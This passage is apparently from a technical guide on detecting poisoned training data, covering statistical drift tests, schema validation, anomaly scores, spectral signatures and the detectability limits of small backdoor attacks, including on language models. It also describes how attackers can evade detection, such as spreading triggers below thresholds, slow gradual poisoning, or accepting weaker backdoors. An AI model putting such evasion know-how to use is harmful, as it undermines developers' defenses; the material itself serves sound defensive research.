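Few attackers could poison a fifth of a dataset. He and colleagues also tried lower rates with the sentence-structure trigger. When 1% of a dataset of 100,000 question-and-sentence pairs was poisoned, the filter missed 0.4% of the poison but deleted 20.6% of the clean records, so only about one deleted record in 21 was poisoned. In a set of film reviews with the same share of poison, it missed 17.1% of the poison. The attacker at C poisoned 0.2% of the purchase, and a score of 7 would probably fall well short of the cut-off.

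Removing most of the poisoned records may also do little to stop an attack. On a set of news articles, a version of He and colleagues' filter that also examined grammar removed 92.8% of the poisoned records, yet the attack still worked 99.5% of the time. They designed the filter around known kinds of trigger and did not test it on newer ones, such as a writing style.

The filter deletes clean records partly because words that nobody planted can also go with particular labels. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) calculated the same kind of score for 28,000 words in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence implies or contradicts the other. A very large number of words stood out, even after a strict correction for the number of tests. The highest-scoring words included plain ones such as "for", "to", "there" and "near". These patterns come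 from the habits of the people who write or select examples.

Gardner and colleagues show that such patterns become easier to spot as a dataset grows. Suppose a word has no real connection with either of two equally common labels, but the people collecting the data discard a share r of the examples that contradict their expectations. Among records containing the word, the share with the expected label then settles at 1/(2 − r). For r = 18%, this is 55%, and the score is 0.1 × √n. With this bias, a word in 100 records gets an unremarkable score of 1, while a word in 10,000 records gets 10.

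A minimum count removes some of the noise. The same kind of check in *CKBP v2* (2023), a benchmark for commonsense reasoning, left out words that occurred fewer than 20 times and flagged 83 of 3,852 words. An attacker who knows the minimum can keep each trigger below it by spreading the poison over several triggers, but the model then has fewer examples from which to learn each backdoor.

### What audits of real datasets have found

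*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) was one of the first detailed audits of a web-scale training set. It examined C4, a set of 365 million documents filtered from Common Crawl's April 2019 crawl. Google Patents supplied more text than any other website. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require filing in a language other than English, so many of those must be machine translations. The audit also found text from test sets in C4, and the share of a test set's inputs that matched ranged from under 2% to over 50%.

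Dodge and colleagues estimated the age of C4's pages from when the Internet Archive first recorded them. By this measure, 92% of the sampled pages dated from 2011 to 2019. A breakdown like this could reveal a sudden burst of new pages, but the archive had recorded only about 65% of C4's addresses, some of them months after the pages appeared.

The audit also grouped 100,000 documents that the filters had removed for containing a "bad" word into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were mainly sexual, and others were about medicine or law. The developers had accidentally removed a lot of harmless text, but nothing in the audit was an attack.

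*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) extended this work to ten datasets totalling more than 35 terabytes. Its tools use two simple operations, counting and searching.

| Finding | Explanation | Attack? |
|---|---|---|
| 7,533 documents in The Pile contain only white space | Not given, but probably faulty processing | No sign of one |
| Over 60% of The Pile's documents have exact copies | Its creators repeated some sources on purpose | No |
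| About half of LAION-2B-en's captions have exact copies | Captions are short, and "Front Cover" alone occurs a million times | No |
| OSCAR has 1.8 million copies of one text | A standard notice about registering on a website | No |
| Nearly 1% of The Pile's documents are exactly 8,194 characters long | Mathematics exercises cut off at that length | No |
| Many documents in C4 have the same length | Templates, such as pages for looking up phone numbers | No |
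| Some groups of pages in C4 shuffle the same keywords | Probably attempts to raise a site's rank in search results | Deliberate, but aimed at search engines |

These audits are weak evidence that the datasets were free of poison, because the researchers were looking for quality and documentation problems. The spike at 8,194 characters consists of about two million documents, roughly 8,000 times as many as the 250 that were enough to create a backdoor. If 250 poisoned documents had been in The Pile, these charts would almost certainly not have revealed them.

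The audits still help an analyst looking for poison, because they show that ordinary mess, such as templates and cut-off text, can cause spikes. The analyst can check those explanations first. Exploration also finds faults in a pipeline, and Elazar and colleagues report that their work helped the makers of Dolma, another open dataset, find bugs in an early version of Dolma's deduplication.

*Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes an index for finding any exact phrase in 45.6 terabytes of text. The researchers used it to search for test questions and found contamination in 12 benchmarks. They also set up a public bulletin to track contamination in new crawls. Such contamination is usually accidental, and they did not present their findings as attacks.

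An analyst could use such an index to find every document containing a suspected trigger, but would have to discover the trigger some other way. The analyst would also need to check the search results by hand. When Elazar and colleagues searched LAION-2B-en for text that looked like phone numbers, only about 7% of the matches they checked were phone numbers.

### How exploration misleads

Anyone who looks at enough charts will find something odd. If an analyst makes 700 charts of clean data and investigates any pattern that chance would produce in one chart out of 100, they will investigate about seven charts. At the same threshold, the 250,000 phrase comparisons would produce about 2,500 false alarms. If a report mentions only the most striking false alarm, it will look far more convincing than it is.

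Averages can hide a small group, as C's 19% hid labeller 3's 16%. Splitting the data more finely reveals such groups but also increases chance variation. If the company divides its purchase by supplier, labeller and day of the month, it gets about 600 groups of 167 messages. Even without tampering, one or two of them will probably have a spam share below 11% or above 29%.

Maps of embeddings can be especially misleading. An embedding may have hundreds of numbers, which programs such as t-SNE and UMAP reduce to two so that people can see the data on a plot. These programs are designed to keep close neighbours together, but the sizes of groups on the map and the gaps between them may mean very little. With some settings, a continuous cloud of points splits into separate groups, and even random numbers can form clumps. A real group of poisoned records may also be hidden inside a larger group.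 Clustering can mislead in a related way, because the usual method, k-means, returns as many clusters as the analyst asks for, whether or not the data has that many groups.

Before investigating an isolated cluster on a map of the embeddings, the analyst can redraw the map with different settings and random seeds, and measure whether the cluster is also separate in the original embeddings. The analyst can also read 20 messages from the cluster and 20 from elsewhere without knowing which are which. If they can't tell the two sets apart, the cluster may be an artefact of the map.

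### Turning a suspicion into a rule

An analyst can't confirm a pattern using the same data in which they found it, since they chose it for standing out there. They can instead write the suspicion down as an exact rule and test it on records that weren't used to find it.

The company could set aside a random half of each supplier's messages before exploring the rest. The explored half would contain about 100 of the 200 poisoned messages and about 30 of the 60 messages with "parking rebate" from other suppliers. From these, the analyst might write down the hypothesis that, among messages containing "parking rebate", C's spam share is lower than the other suppliers'. The analyst would then test this once on the half set aside. Of 2,500 false alarms from the phrase comparisons, only about 25 would pass a second test at the same threshold. If the analyst tested just the ten strongest, most likely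 none would pass.

Near-copies of a message must all go into the same half, or the analyst may confirm a pattern with copies of the records that suggested it. Splitting the data leaves fewer poisoned records in each half, so a trigger that appears in 20 records will appear in only about ten per half. Testing the pattern on the next delivery instead avoids this loss, but the attacker may have stopped by then.

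Some rules need no exploration at all. Rass and Dallinger have experts write if-then rules before seeing the data, for example that a message promising money in return for bank details is spam. A function f turns each set of rules into a number between 0 and 1, and a regression estimates how much weight β each one deserves in predicting an outcome y, such as a label:

y = β₀ + β₁f₁(x) + β₂f₂(x) + … + βₘfₘ(x) + ε

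Here x is the record and ε is the part that the rules leave unexplained. A negative weight means the data contradicts the rule, so either the rule or the labels may be wrong. If two contradictory rules both matter, the labellers may have understood the task differently, or someone may have typed a label into the wrong spreadsheet row. The method can only find patterns that an expert thought to write down, so it complements exploration.

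If the difference between C and the other suppliers passes the second test, it is probably real. To find out whether C's labels are wrong, the company can mix C's "parking rebate" messages with an equal number of others, remove the labels, and ask someone who doesn't know about the suspicion to label them again. If that person marks nearly all of C's "parking rebate" messages as spam, the company has good evidence that the original labels are wrong. The label history can then show which account set them.

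## Testing a new batch against trusted data

The company in the spam example doesn't have time to explore every delivery from scratch. Once its staff know what good data looks like, they can describe it in fixed rules and tests that a program applies to each new batch. Suppose the company has an earlier delivery of 20,000 messages from supplier C. Its staff have checked the labels, and 4,000 messages, or 20%, are spam. The company can use these messages as trusted reference data for C's poisoned delivery, in which only 19% of messages are labeled spam.

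### Writing rules for each field

Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues argue in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019) that errors in the data can cancel out any gain from better algorithms. Google built a system that checks data against a schema before training. A schema is a list of rules about the fields in a dataset, such as their types, ranges, permitted values and expected shares. Google's pipelines validate petabytes of data every day, according to Colyer's *Putting Machine Learning into Production Systems*. Mewald and Polyzotis announced a free version of the software, known as TFDV, in *Introducing TensorFlow Data Validation* (2018).

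TFDV calculates statistics for the trusted data, such as the range of each field and how often each value occurs, and drafts a schema from them. A person corrects and approves the draft. For each new batch, TFDV calculates the same statistics and compares them with the schema to find anomalies. One anomaly on TensorFlow's list is a yes-or-no field, stored as a number, with a value above 1.

A schema for the spam messages might contain the rules below.

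| Field | Rule | C's poisoned delivery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole batch | 20,000 messages | 20,000 | Pass |
| Label | Present in every message | Present in all | Pass |
| Label | Either "spam" or "legitimate" | No other values | Pass |
| Length | 1 to 5,000 words | 3 to 4,120 words | Pass |
| Label | No value's share moves by more than 1 percentage point | Spam falls from 20% to 19% | Pass, just |

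The last rule limits the largest change in any value's share:

d = max |qᵢ − pᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of value i in the trusted data and qᵢ is its share in the new batch. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) reports that Google's team preferred this distance to more mathematical ones because product teams could understand it more easily. For numeric fields, TensorFlow's guide describes an approximate Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. The user sets the limit for both measures.

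A sensible limit is hard to guess. Two clean deliveries of 20,000 messages from the same source typically differ by about 0.4 percentage points in spam share. If the company tightened its limit to 0.5 points, it would flag about one clean delivery in five.

Deequ, a similar tool from Amazon, can help set limits. *Deequ Data Quality Validation for Machine Learning Pipelines* describes how the tool profiles a dataset, suggests rules and derives thresholds from past measurements. If C's spam share averaged 20% over many earlier deliveries, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, a limit of three standard deviations would allow 19.1% to 20.9%, so C's 19% would fail. This works only if the earlier deliveries were clean and C's mix of mail is stable.

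### Revising the rules

Suppose the next delivery contains a third label, "phishing", which breaks the schema. *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (2021) explains that somebody then has to decide whether to correct the data or change the schema. If C has started to label phishing separately, the company adds "phishing" to the permitted list. If one labeller has misread the instructions, C corrects the labels.

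Each exception makes it easier for bad data to pass later, so the company should record who changed a rule and why. *A Unified AI System For Data Quality Control and DataOps Management* (2025) describes a system that combines TFDV with Great Expectations, a tool in which users write rules as readable statements and keep them under version control. A typical rule requires the values in a column to lie between two limits. If someone widens the limits, a reviewer can compare the old and new versions.

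Rules mainly catch accidents. At Google, they helped one team find a text field that was capitalised differently in training and in use, and another find a fault that had left some fields missing from many training records. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023), a study of data problems at Meta, calls schema checks necessary but not sufficient, because most pipelines have some and still suffer many corruptions. It also found that most methods raise alarms about changes engineers expect, such as a rise in clicks on Black Friday. An attacker who changes nothing but a few labels breaks none of the usual rules.

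### Tests for categories, numbers and embeddings

A fixed limit takes no account of how much data there is, whereas a two-sample test does. For a field with a few possible values, the usual choice is the chi-squared test. It compares the observed count O in each cell of a table with the count E that would be expected if both batches had the same shares:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

C's two deliveries together contain 7,800 messages labelled spam out of 40,000, or 19.5%. If nothing had changed, each delivery would have about 3,900 messages labelled spam and 16,100 labelled legitimate. The four actual counts each differ from these by 100, so χ² = 2 × 100²/3,900 + 2 × 100²/16,100, or about 6.4. With two labels and two batches, chance alone gives a value this large about 1.2% of the time. The company would flag the delivery at a threshold of 5% but not at 1%.

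The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test suits a single numeric field, such as message length. For every length x, the analyst works out the share of messages no longer than x in each batch. These shares form two rising curves, F and G, called cumulative distributions, and the test uses the largest vertical gap between them:

D = max |F(x) − G(x)|

With n records in each batch, the 5% threshold is about 1.358 × √(2/n), which is 0.0136 for 20,000 messages per batch. If 48% of the trusted messages and 50% of the new ones had fewer than 60 words, D would be at least 0.02, so the company would flag the batch. The test compares the whole distributions, so it can detect a change that leaves the average the same. It is less sensitive to changes among very short or very long messages, where both curves are close to 0 or 1.

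Testing each number in an embedding separately would miss changes in how the numbers combine. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole embeddings through a similarity function, or kernel, commonly

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

This is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on σ. The analyst calculates the average similarity within the trusted batch, within the new batch, and between the two:

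MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are different trusted messages, and y and y′ are different new ones. If the averages are 0.40 within the trusted batch, 0.42 within the new one and 0.39 between them, MMD² is 0.04. To see whether that is large, a program mixes all the messages, splits them at random into two batches and recalculates MMD², repeating this, say, 999 times. If three of the random splits give at least 0.04, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.004.

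Two batches of 20,000 messages have about 800 million pairs to compare, so analysts often use a sample. A poor choice of σ makes nearly all pairs look equally similar. The analyst must also decide which messages to compare. The attacker at C did not change the text, so embeddings of the whole delivery would look normal. Comparing only messages labelled legitimate would be better, since 200 of the 16,200 such messages from C are really spam.

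### The population stability index

Many companies use the population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring. The analyst divides a field into bins and compares the share in each bin before (pᵢ) and after (qᵢ):

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

By convention, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large change. These limits are rules of thumb, because they do not depend on the number of records and do not correspond to a fixed false-positive rate.

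The PSI for C's labels is only 0.0006. To reach 0.1, the spam share would have to fall from 20% to about 9%, which means relabelling nearly 2,200 of C's 4,000 spam messages. Small batches can instead cause false alarms. Two clean batches of n records each, sorted into ten equally full bins, have an average PSI of about 18/n by chance alone. At 100 records each, that is 0.18, which would count as a moderate change.

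Accounting for sample size turns the index into a test. For two batches of n records, multiplying the PSI by n/2 gives roughly the chi-squared statistic. For C, 0.000637 × 10,000 is again about 6.4. The usual limits ignore sample size, so they may be useful for judging whether a change is large enough to affect a model, but not for finding a small attack.

### Correcting for many tests

A company that tests 60 fields at a threshold of 1% has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm in a clean batch, if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable overall risk by the number of tests. To keep the risk of any false alarm below 5% across five suppliers, the company would require a p-value below 0.01 for each, so C's p-value of 0.012 would no longer be low enough.

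The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict than Bonferroni. It is designed to limit the average share of false alarms among the flagged results, rather than the chance of having any. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its position times 0.05/m, and flags that result and all those before it. Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.008 and 0.012, and seven values above 0.2. Bonferroni flags only the smallest, since its limit is 0.05/10, or 0.005. Benjamini–Hochberg flags the first three, because 0.012 is below 3 × 0.005.

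False alarms also accumulate as tests are repeated. Testing each of five suppliers once a week means 260 tests a year, which at a threshold of 1% produce two or three false alarms on average. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes poisoned data more likely to pass, so it helps to run fewer tests and choose them well.

### How small a change a general test can detect

Suppose an attacker replaces a share e of a batch. If F is the cumulative distribution of the clean data and H is that of the poison, the new distribution is

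G(x) = (1 − e) × F(x) + e × H(x)

Subtracting F(x) leaves G(x) − F(x) = e × (H(x) − F(x)). Both H and F lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can't exceed e. The same limit applies if the attacker deletes a share e instead. To reach the 5% threshold of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test without help from chance, the poison therefore needs

e ≥ 1.358 × √(2/n), or n ≥ 3.69 / e²

For e = 0.2%, the share of poisoned messages in the whole spam purchase, n is about 922,000 messages in each batch. For 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of 100 million, n is about 590 billion documents, 5,900 times as many as the corpus contains.

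| Records in each batch | Smallest share that can reach the threshold | Number of poisoned records |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1.36% | 272 |
| 100,000 | 0.61% | 607 |
| 1 million | 0.19% | 1,921 |
| 100 million | 0.019% | 19,205 |

The smallest share of poisoned records that the test can detect shrinks as batches grow, but the smallest detectable number rises with the square root of n. This is a problem for developers of large models, because the 250 documents that were enough for a backdoor in the 2025 experiments could reach the detection threshold only in batches of about 17,000 or fewer.

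Even these figures are optimistic, because the gap reaches e only if the poison lies entirely to one side of the clean data, such as when every poisoned message is shorter than every clean one. A huge trusted dataset would only halve the number of new records required, because the noise in the new batch remains.

MMD has a similar limit. If poison replaces a share e of a clean batch, the MMD between the batch and the trusted data is e times the MMD between pure poison and clean data. MMD² is therefore proportional to e², while its random variation shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the n needed to detect the poison again grows with 1/e².

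### Aiming a test at a suspected pattern

The limit applies to tests that compare whole batches on one general measure. A test of the right small group can do far better. Suppose the trusted data contains 60 messages with the trigger "parking rebate", 57 of them labelled spam, and the new batch contains just two, both labelled legitimate. If the labels were unrelated to the batch, the chance of this would be

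(5/62) × (4/61) ≈ 0.005

since five of the 62 messages have the label "legitimate". Two poisoned messages are therefore enough to reach a 1% threshold if the analyst already suspects the phrase.

An analyst who searches the 250,000 combinations of phrase and supplier in the earlier example needs a p-value below 0.0000002 after a Bonferroni correction. Seven poisoned messages would still be enough, with a p-value of about 0.00000014, and the attacker at C changed 200.

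This comparison works because the trusted data contains the trigger with its proper label. If an attacker invents a new string, the trusted data will contain no examples of it to compare against. The analyst could flag every new phrase that always has the same label, but new product names constantly appear in ordinary mail, and this rule would flag many of them too.

The rule-based regression of Rass and Dallinger, described in the previous section, is another way to aim a test. It tests whether each expert rule improves the prediction of the label given the other rules, and gives a p-value for each. A program can also generate rules by combining every value of every field, but the number of rules soon becomes enormous. Rass and Dallinger recommend a Bonferroni correction in that case.

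Once a rule is significant, the analyst needs to find the records behind it. For record i and rule j, Rass and Dallinger calculate

ρᵢⱼ = |βⱼ × fⱼ(xᵢ)| / Σₖ |βₖ × fₖ(xᵢ)|

A rule's ρ for a record is its share of all the rules' contributions to the prediction. If three rules contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first has a ρ of 0.6. The software lists the ten records with the highest ρ for each rule. Rass and Dallinger call this a heuristic with no statistical theory behind it.

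They tried the method on house prices and artificial salary data, not on a poisoning attack. In one experiment, they gave men's salaries a different distribution from everyone else's but the same average and variance, so that a test of averages would not detect the difference. Of the eight simple gender rules they list, one was significant, with a p-value of 0.0088. This is above the 0.00625 threshold that a Bonferroni correction for even those eight rules would set. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of the two groups' salaries might have detected the difference more directly.

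The results also depended on the software's settings. The default settings produced 433 significant rules in the house-price data, far more than anyone would want to investigate. In the salary data, some settings produced a direct rule that women earn less, while others required the analyst to infer it from several rules. The method is therefore most useful when experts have a short list of suspicions.

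### Comparing models trained on clean and suspect data

In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) consider a data source that was once clean but that an attacker may since have poisoned. They claim to prove that any attack that works must also be detectable, however much computing power the attacker has.

The developer trains one model on the clean data and another on the suspect data. For each test input, the developer uses each model to score how badly each possible label fits, then converts each score into a p-value, the share of comparison records that fit at least as badly. Labels with p-values above a threshold ε form that model's prediction set of plausible labels. If the two models' prediction sets have no label in common, the method flags the input.

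Suppose an attacker has taught a model to classify stop signs that have a small sticker as speed limit signs. The p-values for a stop sign with the sticker might be as follows.

| Label | Clean model | Suspect model | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Speed limit | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

The largest number in the last column is 0.02, which is below the ε of 0.05. No label is plausible under both models, so the method flags the sign. Without the sticker, both models would probably give "stop sign" a high p-value and the sign would pass.

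The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the records doesn't change the probability of the dataset. For clean, exchangeable data, each prediction set omits the true label with a probability of at most ε. If the two datasets are also independent, both sets contain the true label with a probability of at least (1 − ε)², so false alarms occur for at most 1 − (1 − ε)² of clean inputs, or 9.75% when ε is 0.05. Independence is doubtful when one dataset is an altered copy of the other. Without that assumption, the limit rises only slightly, to the sum of the two error probabilities, which is 2ε, or 10%.

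Detection follows almost directly from how Esfandiari and colleagues define an effective attack. On an input with the trigger, the suspect model's prediction set, its list of plausible labels, must contain only the attacker's label, and the clean model's set must exclude that label, so the two sets can't overlap. The definition excludes attacks that often succeed but don't make the model that confident.

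In their experiments, the researchers added small trigger patches to images from CIFAR10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. They tested 500 clean images and 500 with the trigger, none of which the models had seen in training. The results below are for ε = 0.05.

| Dataset | Poisoned share | Attack success | Trigger images missed | Clean images flagged |
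|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 0.002% | 69.0% | 48.0% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 0.01% | 97.6% | 6.4% | 0% |
| CIFAR10 | 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| GTSRB | 0.01% | 87.8% | 27.5% | 0.16% |
| GTSRB | 0.1% | 99.6% | 2.3% | 0% |
| GTSRB | 1% | 99.98% | 1.7% | 0% |

Strong attacks were easy to detect, with few false alarms. But an attack on GTSRB that worked 88% of the time went undetected on more than a quarter of the trigger images. Attackers may therefore be able to lower their risk of detection by accepting a backdoor that sometimes fails.

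Esfandiari and colleagues also tested Witches' Brew, an attack that makes tiny changes to some training images so that the model misclassifies one particular image, which the attacker leaves untouched. They trained 100 pairs of models with 1.1% of the data poisoned, and the attack succeeded in 35% of trials. With ε at 0.15, the detection method missed 9% of cases and had a false-positive rate of 3%.

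In all these tests, the researchers had examples of inputs the attacker wanted the model to get wrong. A real defender usually doesn't know the trigger or the target, and both models would handle ordinary test inputs in much the same way. The defender could test the models on the suspect training records, some of which would contain the trigger, but the experiments don't show whether this would work because they tested models only on images they had not trained on. The method also requires a trial training run on the suspect data, which is affordable for a small classifier but not for a large language model.

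The theorem covers only labelled data with a limited number of classes and an attacker who alters existing records, so it doesn't apply to text generation or to attacks that add new records. Esfandiari and colleagues also leave open how much clean data a defender needs, and they don't rule out poison whose individual records follow the same distribution as clean ones. The limit on false alarms no longer holds if an honest change, such as C taking on customers in another country, means the new messages are no longer exchangeable with the old.

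### Attack or ordinary drift

Drift is a change in the data over time that nobody intended as an attack. In their 2025 guidance, the NSA and its partners suggest that gradual changes are more likely to be drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones are more likely to come from an attacker. Their advice is about systems already in use, where an attacker may want quick results, and it covers changes in accuracy as well as in data.

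The speed of a change is a weak guide to whether training data has been poisoned or has drifted. Some of the guidance's own examples of drift are abrupt, such as a supplier switching from miles to kilometres or two companies merging, and an attacker can make changes slowly. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied a program that flagged unusual traffic on a large computer network and relearned what was normal every week. In what the paper called a Boiling Frog attack, a simulated attacker added a little extra traffic at first and more each week. The program gradually came to treat this traffic as normal, which made it more likely to miss a later attack. A version that used robust statistics, which give extreme values less influence, was much harder to mislead.

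The spam company would have the same weakness if it compared each delivery only with the one before. Suppose the attacker relabels 20 messages in the first delivery, 40 in the second, and so on up to 200 in the tenth. The spam share falls by 0.1 percentage points each time, and each comparison gives a p-value of about 0.8, so none looks suspicious. By the tenth delivery, the attacker has relabelled 1,100 messages.

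A fixed reference makes this harder. If the company combines the ten deliveries and compares them with 200,000 trusted messages, the p-value is about 0.00001. But genuine drift also adds up, so today's mail may differ from a two-year-old reference for many legitimate reasons. The company can keep the old reference for comparison and add new data to it only after checking a sample of that data by hand.

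A p-value can't be used to distinguish drift from an attack, but checking the labels can help. If C's customers now receive less spam, its labels will still be right, whereas the attack makes some of them wrong. Of C's 16,200 messages labelled legitimate, 200 are really spam, so a random sample of 300 has about a 98% chance of including at least one mislabelled message.

Honest labellers make mistakes too. If they wrongly label 1% of such messages, a clean sample of 300 would contain about three errors and a poisoned one about seven, which is too small a difference to tell them apart reliably. With 3,000 messages, the company would expect about 30 errors in a clean sample and 67 in a poisoned one. At ten seconds a message, checking them would take a little over eight hours.

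## Scoring individual records for suspicion

A batch test can show that C's delivery looks wrong, but not which messages to remove. If the company's staff check 3,000 of C's "legitimate" messages at random, they will find only about 37 of the 200 poisoned ones. They could find more in the same time by checking the most suspicious messages first, so they need a score that a program can use to rank the messages.

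Most scores start from a list of numbers for each record. These can be raw features, such as a message's length and number of links, or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that an existing encoder model produces from text or an image. Other scores use numbers from inside a model that the developer has already trained on the suspect data.

### Distance from the centre and from neighbours

The simplest score measures how far a record lies from the centre of its group. The median is a more robust centre than the mean, because extreme records pull the mean towards themselves. Suppose five messages contain 1, 2, 2, 3 and 42 links. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 16, so the message with 42 links is only two standard deviations from the mean. The median is 2 and the median distance from it is 1, so the same message is 40 times the median distance away.

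For records with several features, the score combines the distances:

D(x) = √( Σⱼ ((xⱼ − mⱼ) / sⱼ)² )

Here xⱼ is feature j of the record, mⱼ is the median of that feature, and sⱼ is the median distance from it.

A single centre works badly when the data contains several ordinary kinds of record. If most of a company's mail is about invoices, a harmless message about football may be further from the centre than the poison. A nearest-neighbour score looks only at a record's surroundings:

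qₖ(x) = distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour

With k = 5, the score is high only if fewer than five other records are close by. Six near-copies of a poisoned message would all get low scores, because each has five close neighbours. Measuring the distance to trusted reference data avoids this problem.

*Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) was an early test of such scores. The researchers split a small trusted dataset by label and scored each new record by its distance from trusted records with the same label. They set the cut-off so that, for example, 99% of the trusted records would pass. On Spambase, a collection of spam and ordinary e-mails, they used 200 trusted messages and attacked a simple classifier with messages designed to do as much damage as possible. Adding poison equal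 to 20% of the training data raised the classifier's error rate from 11.2% to 19.5%. Filtering by distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour reduced it to 11.4%.

The attack was easy to detect because its designers did not limit how strange the poisoned messages could look. Changing only the labels of real messages caused less damage but was harder to detect. With 20% of labels changed, the error rate was 18.0% without the filter and 14.9% with it, so filtering undid less than half the damage.

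The choice of score also mattered. A score that compared the density of data around a record with the density around its neighbours did best on Spambase, which has 54 features per message. It did worst on images of handwritten digits with 784 features, probably because density is hard to estimate with so many features.

### Labels that disagree with their neighbours

A poisoned message from C has ordinary text but the wrong label, so it makes sense to compare its label with those of similar messages. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) gives a rule for this. For each record, a program finds the k most similar records and the most common label among them. If the share of those k records with that label is at least a threshold η, between 0.5 and 1, the program assigns that label to the record.

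They tested the rule on three small datasets, with 100 training records each, against an attacker who chose the most damaging labels to change. Changing 20% of the labels multiplied the error rate on Spambase by 4.5. With the rule, the error rate was close to that of a classifier trained on clean data. Without an attack, the rule made the classifier slightly worse, probably because it changed some correct labels.

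The rule can backfire if poisoned records are close together. In the spam example, 260 messages contain "parking rebate", and 203 of them, including the 200 poisoned ones, are labelled "legitimate". Suppose that all 260 are mainly about parking and so are one another's nearest neighbours. About 78% of a message's neighbours would then be labelled "legitimate". The poisoned labels would look right, and with η at 0.5, the rule would help the attacker by relabelling most of the 57 correctly labelled spam messages as legitimate. If the phrase instead appears in spam about many subjects, most of a poisoned message's neighbours will be ordinary spam, and the rule should work.

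### Spectral signatures

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) score records by the traces a backdoor leaves inside a trained model. The trigger strongly predicts the attacker's label, so the model learns to respond strongly to it. This shifts the model's internal representations of the poisoned records (lists of numbers much like embeddings) in roughly the same direction.

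To find that direction, the developer first trains a model on the suspect data. For each class, a program then takes the representation Rᵢ of every record from one of the model's later layers and subtracts the class average R̄. Next, it finds the direction v along which the results vary most. The score of record i is its squared distance from the average along that direction:

τᵢ = ((Rᵢ − R̄) · v)²

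The developer removes the records with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest.

Suppose a class has six messages with only two numbers each, and message 6 is poisoned. The average representation is (2, 2).

| Message | Representation | After subtracting the average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 3) | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| 3 | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) | 4 |
| 4 | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | 0 |
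| 5 | (1, 2) | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| 6 | (7, 2) | (5, 0) | 25 |

In the third column, the squares of the first numbers add up to 32 and the squares of the second numbers add up to 2, so the messages vary most in the first number. The direction v is therefore (1, 0), and message 6 has by far the highest score.

If each representation had only two numbers, plain distance from the average would work just as well. Real representations may have hundreds, and small variations in all of them add up. If a representation has 500 numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, a typical clean record is about 22.4 from the average. A record that a trigger has shifted by 5 in one direction is about 22.9 away, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Measured only along the direction of the shift, however, that record is five standard deviations from the rest.

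The program can find that direction only if enough records share the shift. Tran and colleagues prove that the score separates the two groups reliably if

‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where the left side is the squared distance between the groups' averages, σ² is the most that either group varies in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the class. For ε = 10%, the averages have to be at least 7.7σ apart. In the spam purchase, 200 of the 80,200 messages labelled legitimate are poisoned, or 0.25%, so the required distance is 49σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest possible constant. Still, it suggests that the method works less well when poison is rare.

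The researchers tested the method on the CIFAR-10 photographs, adding 250 or 500 images with a small mark and the wrong label to one class of 5,000. In most runs, filtering removed all or nearly all of these images, and the retrained model misclassified marked images about as often as a model trained on clean data. Applying the same calculation to the raw images did not work, even though the mark was always in the same place. The method also worked when they merged cats and dogs into a single, more varied class.

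The algorithm also removes a lot of clean data. It removes one and a half times the largest plausible number of poisoned records from every class, because the developer doesn't know which class the attacker chose. If that number is 250 and there are ten classes, it removes 375 images from each class, or 3,750 in total. At most 250 of these are poisoned, so the precision is at most 6.7%.

### Training a trial model first

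Spectral signatures need a trained model, so a developer who wants to use them before the main training run first has to train a smaller trial model on the suspect data. The score works only if this model learns the backdoor. In the eight runs with 250 poisoned images among Tran and colleagues' main results, filtering left more poison behind when the first model had learned the backdoor less well.

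| How often the backdoor worked before filtering | Poisoned images left, of 250 |
|---|---|
| 74.2% | 57 |
| 83.3% | 24 |
| 88.8% | 10 |
| 89.8% | 7 |
| 97.9% or more (four runs) | 0 |

For language models, this makes it risky to train the trial model on only a sample of the data. In the 2025 backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues, the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens and the 600-million-parameter model on 12 billion. If a developer trained the small model on a random 12 billion of the large model's tokens, the sample would contain only about 12 of the 250 poisoned documents, probably too few for the model to learn the backdoor. Training the small model on all 260 billion tokens would avoid this and take about 5% of the computation of the main run. But pretraining text has no class labels, so the developer would also have to group the documents in some other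 way, such as by topic.

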